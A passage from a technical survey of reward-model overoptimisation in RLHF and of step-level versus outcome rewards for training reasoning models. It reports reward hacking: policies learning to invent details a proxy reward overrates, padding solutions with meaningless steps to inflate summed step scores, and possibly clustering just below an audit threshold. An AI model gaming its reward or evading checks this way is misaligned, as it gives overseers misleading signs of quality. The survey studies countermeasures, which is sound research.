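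The scores partly explain the difference. Before training, the Qwen proxy rated invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the gold models rated them about one standard deviation below. The Llama proxy did not rate Qwen's inventions above honest uncertainty. It did rate the Llama policy's inventions 0.56 higher, but that policy still learned to invent much less. Scores on the starting policy's answers therefore don't fully predict what training will produce, since the policy may learn to give a different kind of answer that scores even higher.

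### Ensembles and KL penalties

A reward model's errors depend partly on chance, such as the order in which it saw its training data. If several reward models score the same answer and only one of them overrates it, the others can reveal the error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of such an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

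$$R=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

Suppose five reward models score one answer 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and all score a second answer 0.7. The first answer ranks higher by the mean (0.8 to 0.7), but the second ranks higher by the minimum (0.7 to 0.4). With $\lambda=0.5$, the disagreement penalty lowers the first answer's mean score to 0.62, so the second ranks higher here too.

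Coste and colleagues trained five copies of each proxy reward model and used them to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In half of their experiments they swapped a quarter of the labels, since human annotators disagree about that often. For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 samples. The final gold reward was about 30 percent higher with an ensemble than with a single proxy, and about 75 percent higher when the labels were noisy. They found no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised disagreement between its members, but using the mean score did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

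With PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining a KL penalty of 0.01 with either the minimum score or the disagreement penalty prevented overoptimisation without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which left the policy with clearly less gold reward than it could have reached.

This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for KL penalties used alone. In their runs, a penalty allowed a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward depended only on the divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. It can keep a policy from going past the point where gold reward peaks, but it doesn't raise the peak, and choosing the right strength requires knowing where the peak is. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

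An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. If all five reward models wrongly give the first answer 2.0, the minimum is 2.0 and the disagreement is zero. Coste and colleagues started all five copies from the same language model and trained them on identical data, so they differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Earlier work cited by Wang, Du and colleagues, including a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensemble members with the same pretraining make correlated errors. The large gains from five near-identical copies suggest that much of the error in these small proxies, the main ones of which had only 44 million parameters, was due to chance. Larger proxies still benefited, but the experiments don't measure how much shared error remained.

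### Retraining the reward model between rounds

As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A natural remedy is to stop, collect labels on the new answers, train a fresh reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the total gold reward is

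$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln d+\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\ln k\big)$$

Splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds therefore adds $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\ln k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}d$, the third $0.41\,\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}d$, so each additional round helps less, even under ideal assumptions.

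Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round they added labels for answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. After the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the gain came by the third round, and every variant they tried still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

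Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Sampling from all rounds but keeping the total at one round's worth worked less well, so much of the advantage seems to come from having more data. Newer labels also help. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts held up far better than the first one, even though it had no more data.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered just as much. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original policy every time and keeping only the improved reward model. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Continued training had made its answers less varied, so the improved reward model had few distinct answers to score. Starting from a point between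 the latest policy and the earlier one helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

This is a problem for the formula's optimistic prediction, which assumes that each round starts where the last one stopped. The prediction also assumes short rounds, but Wolf and colleagues ran each round well past its peak. Shorter rounds might have left the policy in a better state for the next.

They also tried combining the reward models from all rounds. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, this was no better than using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round, taking either the mean or the minimum of the models' scores came close to the results of pooling all the data.

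### Checking some answers with the gold model

Retraining uses new gold labels only between rounds. Wang, Du and colleagues instead let the gold reward into training for a random sample of answers. With probability $p$ they replace an answer's proxy reward by

$$R=\text{gold}-F\cdot\max(0,\;\text{proxy}-\text{gold}-\tau)$$

where $F$ sets the size of a fine and $\tau$ is a tolerance that 90 percent of the starting policies' answers stay within. For an invented example, take an answer with a proxy reward of 2.0, a gold reward of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.5. If nobody checks it, it earns 2.0. If someone does, it earns $-4.5$ with $F=5$ and $-49.5$ with $F=50$.

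They compared rare checks with large fines and frequent checks with small ones, keeping $pF=1$ so that the expected fine was the same. The policy now trained partly on the gold reward, so that reward was no longer an independent measure. Instead, the two Gemma judges compared each trained policy's answers to 300 prompts with the starting policy's. All runs used the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy.

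| Share of answers checked | Fine $F$ | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | none | 68.0% |
| 8.2%, chosen by disagreement between two proxies | 20 | 73.1% |
| All | none | 75.7% |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones, by 3.9 points for each tenfold increase in frequency (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came from increasing the share of answers checked from 2 to 5 percent. Checking 5 percent recovered nearly half of the gap between training with no gold reward and training with gold reward on every answer. Large fines also made training erratic, because the few answers that incurred one dominated the update.

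A higher checking rate also puts more gold reward into training, which could raise quality even without deterrence. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this with checks that carried no fine and found a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 for the same number of checks with fines. But they ran that control only at a 5 percent checking rate, so it doesn't show how much of the result at 20 percent comes from the extra gold reward.

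The targeted checks were applied to answers that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did. They gave the highest win rate of any partial scheme, but used more checks than planned because disagreement between the proxies grew as the policy changed. Per check, they were about as effective as random checks. The policy may also learn to evade a fixed threshold. Wang, Du and colleagues found 3.7 percent more answers just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would contain, compared with 0.1 percent under random checks. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, which includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

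### A Bayesian reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the language model's internal features. Theirs computes

$$r(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\Phi$$

where the vector $\theta$ records how strongly each of $K$ factors is present in the answer, and $\Phi$ holds the weight of each factor for all answers. Neither may contain negative numbers. Training treats both as uncertain and penalises them for departing from a prior that favours values near zero. A factor that helps explain people's preferences throughout the data keeps its weight, while one that misleads as often as it helps should end up with a weight close to zero.

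The Bayesian method seems to weaken the effect of length. On pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. Duan and colleagues report that under best-of-n, the gold reward fell further below the proxy score as KL divergence grew when the proxy was an ordinary reward model, but rose along with it when the proxy was Bayesian.

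Their results for trained policies are less convincing. They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, tested them on eight benchmarks, and reported average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting models. But the averages they give for the starting models don't match the individual benchmark results. Recalculated from those results, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the first model's gain. On the second model, four of the five comparison methods have a higher average than the Bayesian method.

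Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training. On average they preferred the trained model in 51 percent of cases and the original in 31 percent, but one preferred the original in 42 percent and the other in 20 percent. The comparison shows that training on this reward model can improve answers, but it doesn't show that an ordinary reward model would have done worse, because the experts compared the trained model only with the original.

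### Errors in the gold reward

Most of these experiments measure quality by a gold reward that is itself the output of a model and can be wrong. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a small proxy reward model selected an answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from increasingly large sets of samples. From 10 samples it selected "A sponge", which is correct and received a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 it selected a description of a tornado, which received −0.34. From 30,000 it selected a description of a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", which received 0.55, more than the correct answer. Averaging over many prompts smooths out such errors if they are random, but not if the gold model consistently favours a certain style.

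Wang, Du and colleagues guarded against this by averaging two gold models and checking them against judges from other families. The gold models are not very independent, since their scores correlate at 0.925 and they come from the same families as the policies and proxies. The Gemma judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86 percent of the calibration pairs.

The gold reward and the judges' win rate can therefore conflict when used to assess a countermeasure, and in one case they did. Wang, Du and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of the scores from a Qwen and a Llama proxy. Compared with training on the Qwen proxy alone, the final gold reward rose from 1.67 to 1.78 and the unmatched share fell from 41 to 22 percent. The ensemble was a success by the standard of most studies in this section, but the judges' win rate dropped from 66.6 to 61.4 percent, and the average answer grew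 from 424 to 728 tokens. The drop in win rate may be partly chance, because there were only two training runs and they differed noticeably. A length penalty did badly on both measures, with a gold reward of 1.27 and a win rate of 60.4 percent.

This design can only reveal errors that the proxy and the gold model don't share. If both overrate a confident tone, both scores rise and the policy appears to improve. Gao and colleagues similarly point out that people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and that an experiment taking their labels as the truth can't measure the resulting harm.

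## Preference pairs built from step scores compared with outcome labels

The experiments in the previous section varied the reward model or the optimisation method. A developer who trains with DPO can also vary how the preference pairs are built, ranking two solutions by their final answers or by their step scores. Step scores take more effort to obtain, so they are worth using only if they produce a better policy.

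### Right solutions over wrong ones

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, labelled solutions only by their final answers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they sampled 30 solutions per problem from Llama-2-70B-Chat and used an answer checker to separate the right ones from the wrong ones. They added the human-written solution to the right ones so that this group was never empty. Pairing right solutions with wrong ones gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They trained on these pairs, sampled again from the new policy, and repeated the process for four rounds.

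Their loss adds a term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(u_\theta)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution and $\alpha$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the added term. This term is the ordinary loss for imitating text, and it keeps the chosen solution likely, which the DPO term alone doesn't ensure.

| Benchmark | Before training | Plain DPO | First round | Last round |
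|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, plain DPO trained on the same pairs scored 11 points lower than the first round, a difference due to the added term alone. Without that term, the chosen solutions became less likely as training went on. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy only from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round with fresh samples raised it to 78.0%.

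These scores are outdated as a measure of what models can do, but they still matter here. Much of the work on step-level pairs uses plain DPO as its outcome baseline, and that baseline can be more than ten points below what is achievable with the same labels.

### What the final answer leaves out

In the earlier example with four solutions, training on outcome labels makes B's faulty step more likely because B's answer is right. It also makes D's good steps less likely because D's answer is wrong. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the steps in a solution, so it penalises D's five good steps as much as its doubtful one.

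Lucky answers are a particular problem with multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses among four options has a 99.98 percent chance of getting at least one right answer in 30 samples, so it produces "good" solutions even to questions it can't solve. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this for ARC and conclude from the rising accuracy that their method is robust to it. But the ARC test also grades only the final answer, so it can't show whether the reasoning got worse.

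Training lowers the probability of good steps that appear in wrong solutions, but this is partly offset because sound opening steps also appear in correct solutions, where training raises their probability. When the two solutions in a pair share their opening word for word, the two effects cancel exactly for that opening. Independently sampled solutions rarely share an opening this way, so some noise remains.

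### Pairs of two right solutions

Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, addressed the problem of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. They kept the standard DPO loss and the pairs that prefer a right solution to a wrong one, and added pairs in which both solutions are right but one has better step scores.

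The scores came from a PRM trained on rollouts for a tenth of the training questions. A step's score is the estimated probability that at least a set number of its rollouts succeed (two for logic questions, three for maths), and a solution's score is the product of its step scores. Two correct solutions form a pair only if their scores differ by more than a set margin. In the four-solution example, A scores 0.729 and B scores 0.361, a difference of 0.368, so they would form a pair with a margin of 0.3 but not with 0.5.

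They tested several margins with Llama-2-7B on LogiQA-v2, a set of multiple-choice logic questions:

| Margin | Pairs of two right solutions | Share of all pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome pairs only | 0 | 0% | 54.4 |
| 0.7 | 14,678 | 9.9% | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 27,682 | 17.2% | 55.5 |
| 0.3 | 46,318 | 25.8% | 50.4 |

The best margin raises the score by 1.1 points and the loosest lowers it by 4, presumably because small differences in the product are mostly noise. In the main results, the outcome baseline is 53.1, which makes the gain 2.4 points. With 1,572 test questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. After another round of training, the lead over outcome pairs falls to 0.6 points.

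Accuracy is a poor test of this method because the method is meant to improve the reasoning behind correct answers. Jiao and colleagues took 261 questions that both policies had answered correctly and asked GPT-4 to compare the solutions. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on step-scored pairs overall in 67.8 percent of cases, but judged its reasoning more sound in only 52.5 percent. Nearly 60 percent of that policy's solutions were more concise. Some of the overall preference may therefore reflect brevity, since multiplying step scores favours shorter solutions even when their reasoning is no better.

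Using the same PRM to choose which correct solutions to fine-tune on made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on all the correct solutions gave 47.8 percent on LogiQA-v2, and fine-tuning on only the top-ranked ones gave between 47.9 and 48.1 percent.

### Training on the first wrong step

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) accounted for the correct steps that wrong solutions can contain. They sampled solutions from the starting model, kept those with wrong answers, and had GPT-4 or a person find the first wrong step in each. The model then generated new continuations from the correct steps before the error, and they took a correct step from these to replace the wrong one.

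If $p$ is the correct opening, $s_w$ the correct next step and $s_l$ the wrong one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,p)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,p)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the opening treated as part of the prompt. The terms for $p$ also cancel in ordinary DPO when both full solutions begin with $p$, so Step-DPO differs only in dropping everything after the first differing step. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes Step-DPO as more a method of constructing data than a step-wise loss.

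Lai and colleagues report a gain of nearly 3 points on MATH for models with over 70 billion parameters, using about 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps. They also found that correct reasoning steps written by the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, which the model would have been unlikely to produce.

The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MATH, the changes ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points. Xu and colleagues used the two models of this size that Lai and colleagues had released and trained the other two with the released code and data.

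Other groups have since replaced the GPT-4 labels. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a Step-DPO baseline that takes its step labels from eight or more rollouts, so results reported as "Step-DPO" don't always come from the same kind of label.

### Weighting every step

Xu and colleagues' own method trains on whole solutions but gives each step a weight. The weights multiply the steps' contributions to the DPO gradient. For a step with score $r_i$ they are

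$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(chosen)},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(rejected)}$$

Training therefore gives the most weight to the best steps of the chosen solution and the worst steps of the rejected one. The effect is mild at the paper's setting of $\gamma=0.5$. If C is the rejected solution, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, its steps get weights of 29, 30 and 41 percent. With scores between 0 and 1, no step can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution.

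The weights of each solution also add up to 1, so a twelve-step solution no longer gets more total weight than a three-step one. Xu and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to plain DPO when $\gamma$ approaches zero, but this normalisation would remain and could explain some of the difference between the two methods. However, they report that accuracy falls when $\gamma$ is too low as well as when it is too high, which suggests that the scores also contribute.

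The scores come from a model described as a process reward model (PRM), though its training data contain no separate judgement of any step. The data consist of 32 sampled solutions per problem, and every step has the outcome label of its whole solution. A good step in a wrong solution gets the label 0, but the same kind of step also appears in right solutions with the label 1, so the model can learn how often such steps lead to right answers. Each step's label is therefore a rollout label based on a single rollout, the rest of the solution. Using more rollouts per step changed best-of-15 accuracy by only about a point, although that result measures how well the PRM selects solutions, not how well its scores work for training.

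The same scores are also used to select the preference pairs. For each problem, each of the four correct solutions with the highest mean step scores is paired with each of the four incorrect solutions with the lowest, giving 16 pairs.

### Pairs from tree search

Step-DPO and Full-Step-DPO start from complete solutions. A tree search instead samples several next steps, extends the promising ones more often, and records a Q-value for each step, which is the average of the rewards found after it. Alternative steps at the same point in the tree follow the same earlier steps, so the search also produces step-level pairs. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), MCTS-DPO trains the model to prefer steps with high Q-values to steps with low ones, and bases those values on the model's evaluation of its own work.

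Choosing the steps with the highest and lowest estimates also selects for noise. Suppose six alternative steps all have a true success rate of 0.5, and the search estimates each from eight rollouts. The highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 0.44 on average, even though the steps are equally good.

Two methods try to use more information from the tree than one pair per branching point provides. *TPO* (2024) trains on ranked lists of solutions and adjusts each step's reward by how closely the step is related to its competitor, so that training concentrates on the steps that differ. *CPL* (2024) includes both steps' estimated advantages in the DPO loss, so that pairs with a large gap are treated differently from near-ties. It also criticises methods that repair only the first error for exploring too few alternative solutions.

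*GPO* (2025) concentrates training on critical steps. It proves, for a simplified variant, that DPO on single steps ranked by advantage has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights steps by advantage. Its version of DPO reached 86.8 percent accuracy on MATH, compared with 82.4 percent for plain DPO. On both the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, it reached 26.7 percent, compared with 20 percent for plain DPO, a difference of two problems out of 30 each year.

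Agents that operate websites can provide shared openings without a search, because separate attempts often reach the same page. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes building pairs from such attempts. A checker passes or fails each action, and each pair combines a passing and a failing action from different attempts at the same page with the same goal. For example, if the goal asked for "High" priority, the pair might prefer setting the priority field to "High" over setting it to "Low". Jia and colleagues' theory is most favourable to outcome labels when different beginnings lead to the same state, as they do here, so step labels may be least needed in the setting where they are easiest to use.

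### A policy that judges its own steps

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate reward model during preference training. At each point in a solution, the policy writes six candidate next steps and compares them two at a time. The steps that win the most and fewest comparisons form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six tie, the policy goes back one step. The loss is the same as in Step-DPO.

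They compared this with an older self-rewarding method in which the policy scores whole solutions. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-Math models and applied initial fine-tuning, then three rounds of preference training. The figures are average accuracies on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Method | After fine-tuning | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Judging whole solutions | 51.9 | 53.1 |
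| 7 billion parameters | Judging steps | 51.3 | 55.7 |
| 72 billion parameters | Judging whole solutions | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 72 billion parameters | Judging steps | 55.9 | 60.6 |

Much of the difference comes from the two smallest benchmarks, which have 30 and 40 problems. On the other four, the larger model gained 1.3 points from judging steps and 0.2 from judging whole solutions, and the smaller model gained 2.6 and 0.9.

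The baseline scores whole solutions rather than checking their answers, and this scoring is less reliable than comparing steps. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its agreement with people was 0.88 for comparing two steps but only 0.32 for scoring a whole solution. Comparing whole solutions in pairs would have been a fairer baseline.

The policy also learned to judge with help from human step labels and a stronger model. Its initial fine-tuning used about 4,200 step comparisons on which OpenAI's o1 agreed with a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K.

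Training on self-judged steps led to fewer, longer steps. Over the three rounds, the larger model's solutions to MATH problems went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became 58 percent longer, so the total length hardly changed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues link the change in step length partly to the model's preferences as a judge. A policy can apparently win comparisons by putting more into each step, which a score for the whole solution wouldn't reward in the same way.

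### The results side by side

In this table, "outcome baseline" means plain DPO on right-over-wrong pairs, except in the last row, where it means self-rewarding on whole solutions.

| Method | Base model | Training pairs for the step method | Benchmark | Before | Outcome baseline | Step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right solutions | Llama-2-7B | 161,140 | LogiQA-v2 | 45.5 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
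| Two right solutions | Gemma-2B | from 25,000 questions | GSM8K | 45.8 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Two right solutions | Gemma-2B | from 25,000 questions | MATH | 14.1 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| Two right solutions | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | from 55,000 questions | MATH | 45.1 | 46.3 | 46.8 |
| Step-DPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | about 10,000 | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 16 per problem | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
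| Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B-SFT | about 10,000 | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B-SFT | 16 per problem | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 55.4 |
| Full-Step-DPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 16 per problem | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 35.0 |
| Self-judged steps | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | from 2,400 questions | six benchmarks | 51.3 | 53.1 | 55.7 |

### Whether finer labels explain the gains

The largest gaps in the table appear where the baseline failed. Plain DPO lowered Qwen2-7B-SFT's score from 53.9 to 20.0 percent on MATH and from 88.3 to 27.3 percent on GSM8K. Drops this large show that the training was unstable, not that final answers contain too little information. Pang and colleagues' added loss term is an obvious fix to try, and it needs no step labels.

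DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT gives a better comparison, because plain DPO did not degrade it. On this model, Step-DPO beat plain DPO by 1.2 points on MATH but lost to it by 0.7 on GSM8K. Full-Step-DPO beat plain DPO by 1.5 points on MATH and 0.6 on GSM8K. These differences are small, since the sampling error of a single score is about 0.7 points on MATH and 0.9 on GSM8K.

Several of the step methods also used a stronger model. Step-DPO used GPT-4 to find errors, and the self-judging policy learned from o1. Full-Step-DPO avoids this for Qwen2-7B-SFT, because Xu and colleagues built the scorer on that model and trained it on the model's own solutions. But for Llama-3-8B-SFT and a weaker Mistral model, the step scores came from a model much better at maths. Those two models also gained the most, at 2.3 to 3.7 points over their starting scores, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 for the other two.

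More pairs alone can't explain the results. Jiao and colleagues got their worst score with the most pairs, and *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that DPO on the best 5,000 of 16,500 pairs did about as well as DPO on all of them. Choosing pairs by the difference in step coherence, a measure of reasoning quality, worked best. The paper also argues that the correctness of the final answer isn't what makes preference pairs useful for reasoning. This supports looking at the steps when choosing pairs, which doesn't require a different loss or a label on each step. Jiao and colleagues' experiment didn't include a control run that replaced the pairs of two right solutions with 27,682 extra right-over-wrong pairs.

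The effect of where sampling starts is harder to separate from the effect of the labels. A rollout label is an outcome label for a continuation that starts partway through a solution. Methods that use rollouts or tree search therefore differ from the outcome baseline mainly in drawing extra samples from chosen points and comparing alternatives that share an opening. A fair test would branch from the same points, pair a continuation that reaches a correct answer with one that reaches a wrong answer, and train on both in full with ordinary DPO. If this performed as well as Step-DPO, the shared openings would account for the gain. Neither Jiao and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran this comparison.

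*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest to holding the samples fixed. It labels individual functions in generated code by running them, and trains with a variant of KTO, a loss that takes single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. DPO and ordinary KTO used the same pool of candidate programs without the function labels. In one set of results, the method with function labels beat DPO on four of seven scores, by 1.1 to 1.9 points, and tied on the other three. This method differs from DPO in its loss as well as its labels, so ordinary KTO is the cleaner control for the effect of the labels. Running code also gives more dependable labels than a PRM's estimate of a reasoning step, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

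## Step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Preference pairs reduce step scores to a choice between two solutions or two steps. Reinforcement learning can use the scores directly, as rewards for solutions the policy has just written. This keeps more of the information in the scores, but over thousands of attempts the policy can also learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates. In one experiment below, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the DeepSeek-R1 paper lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

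### Group-relative policy optimisation

Much of this work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO trains a second network to predict how well an answer will turn out, and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group average:

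$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $y_i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The update then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20 percent, which keeps a single update from going too far.

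Suppose the four solutions from the earlier example form a group. An answer checker gives A and B a reward of 1 and C and D a reward of 0, so the advantages are $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$. B's lucky answer gets as much credit as A's sound one. If all four solutions were right, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group. This happens more often as the policy improves. When Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and an answer checker in *PAPO*, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent. Step scores could help with both problems, because they differ between solutions with the same outcome.

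### Why a sum of step scores rewards easy steps

The simplest way to use a PRM here is to add up a solution's step scores and treat the total as its reward. Here are the resulting GRPO advantages for the same group, with the minimum for comparison:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum of the step scores | −0.28 | −0.57 | −0.85 | +1.70 |
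| Minimum of the step scores | +1.45 | −0.48 | −1.26 | +0.29 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, training makes D more likely and the other three solutions less likely, including the only sound one. The PRM may be right about D's five easy steps, but each of them adds 0.97 to the reward. Padding D with another easy step would therefore raise the reward by 0.97, while fixing the mistake by replacing the doubtful last step with a sound one scoring 0.97 would raise it by only 0.37.

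Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, but this doesn't remove the problem. D's first step would get 5.45 and its last 0.6, and each easy step added at the end would raise the credit of every earlier step.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, adding the scores of a rollout-trained PRM to the reward from an answer checker. The model learned to raise its reward by adding meaningless steps. One solution began with ordinary steps that scored above 0.9, then continued with steps containing only an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing". The PRM gave these steps low scores, from 0.12 to 0.20, but each positive score still added to the total, which reached 146.

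The policy solved 24.9 percent of MATH problems before training and 30.6 percent after training on the checker alone. With the raw step scores added, it solved 11.2 percent after one pass through the data. Standardising the step scores, as Shao and colleagues had done, delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7 percent after two passes and 12.4 percent after five. Adding a learned ORM to the checker made no difference, probably because an ORM only estimates the result that the checker already provides.

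### Clipping and differencing

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two corrections that stop extra steps from adding to the total. Clipping replaces each step score $r_k$ by

$$\min(r_k-\eta,\;0)$$

for a chosen threshold $\eta$. Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones cost something. With $\eta=0.9$, the totals are 0 for A, $-0.5$ for B, $-0.8$ for C and $-0.3$ for D, and no number of further easy steps would improve D's.

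Differencing subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with $K$ steps, step $k$ earns

$$\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & \text{if } k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k=K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k=K\end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to the first score because all the later scores cancel, so D's total is 0.97 however many steps it has. The rewards from step $k$ onwards likewise add up to $r_k$, so each step except the last gets credit only for its own score. The checker's reward covers the last step.

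With the checker, clipping the step scores gave 30.3 percent on MATH, differencing them gave 30.7, and doing both gave 31.4. The best result is only 0.9 points above the checker alone, little more than the sampling error of one score. The consistency of the gains across models is better evidence. Gao, Xu and colleagues compared the checker alone with the checker plus corrected step scores on six models, using three measures of accuracy, and the step scores helped in every case but one.

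Common corrections for length did worse in a simpler test, which compared the rewards of a correct solution and a padded version of it. Subtracting a constant amount from the reward for each step still favoured solutions padded with nonsense steps. Dividing the reward by length favoured the padded version when its last sentence was repeated often enough.

### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point to a mismatch between selection and training. In best-of-n, researchers often score a solution by its worst step, but in reinforcement learning they add the scores up. Their method, PURE, trains for the minimum as well. If step $w$ has the lowest score in an $n$-step solution, the credit for step $t$ is

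$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get zero because they can't change the minimum score.

Zero is only neutral if bad steps score below it, as they do with the PRM in this study. To see the effect, put the example's scores on a scale from −1 to 1, so that 0.97 becomes 0.94 and 0.4 becomes −0.2:

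| Solution and rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, sum of later scores | 1.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | |
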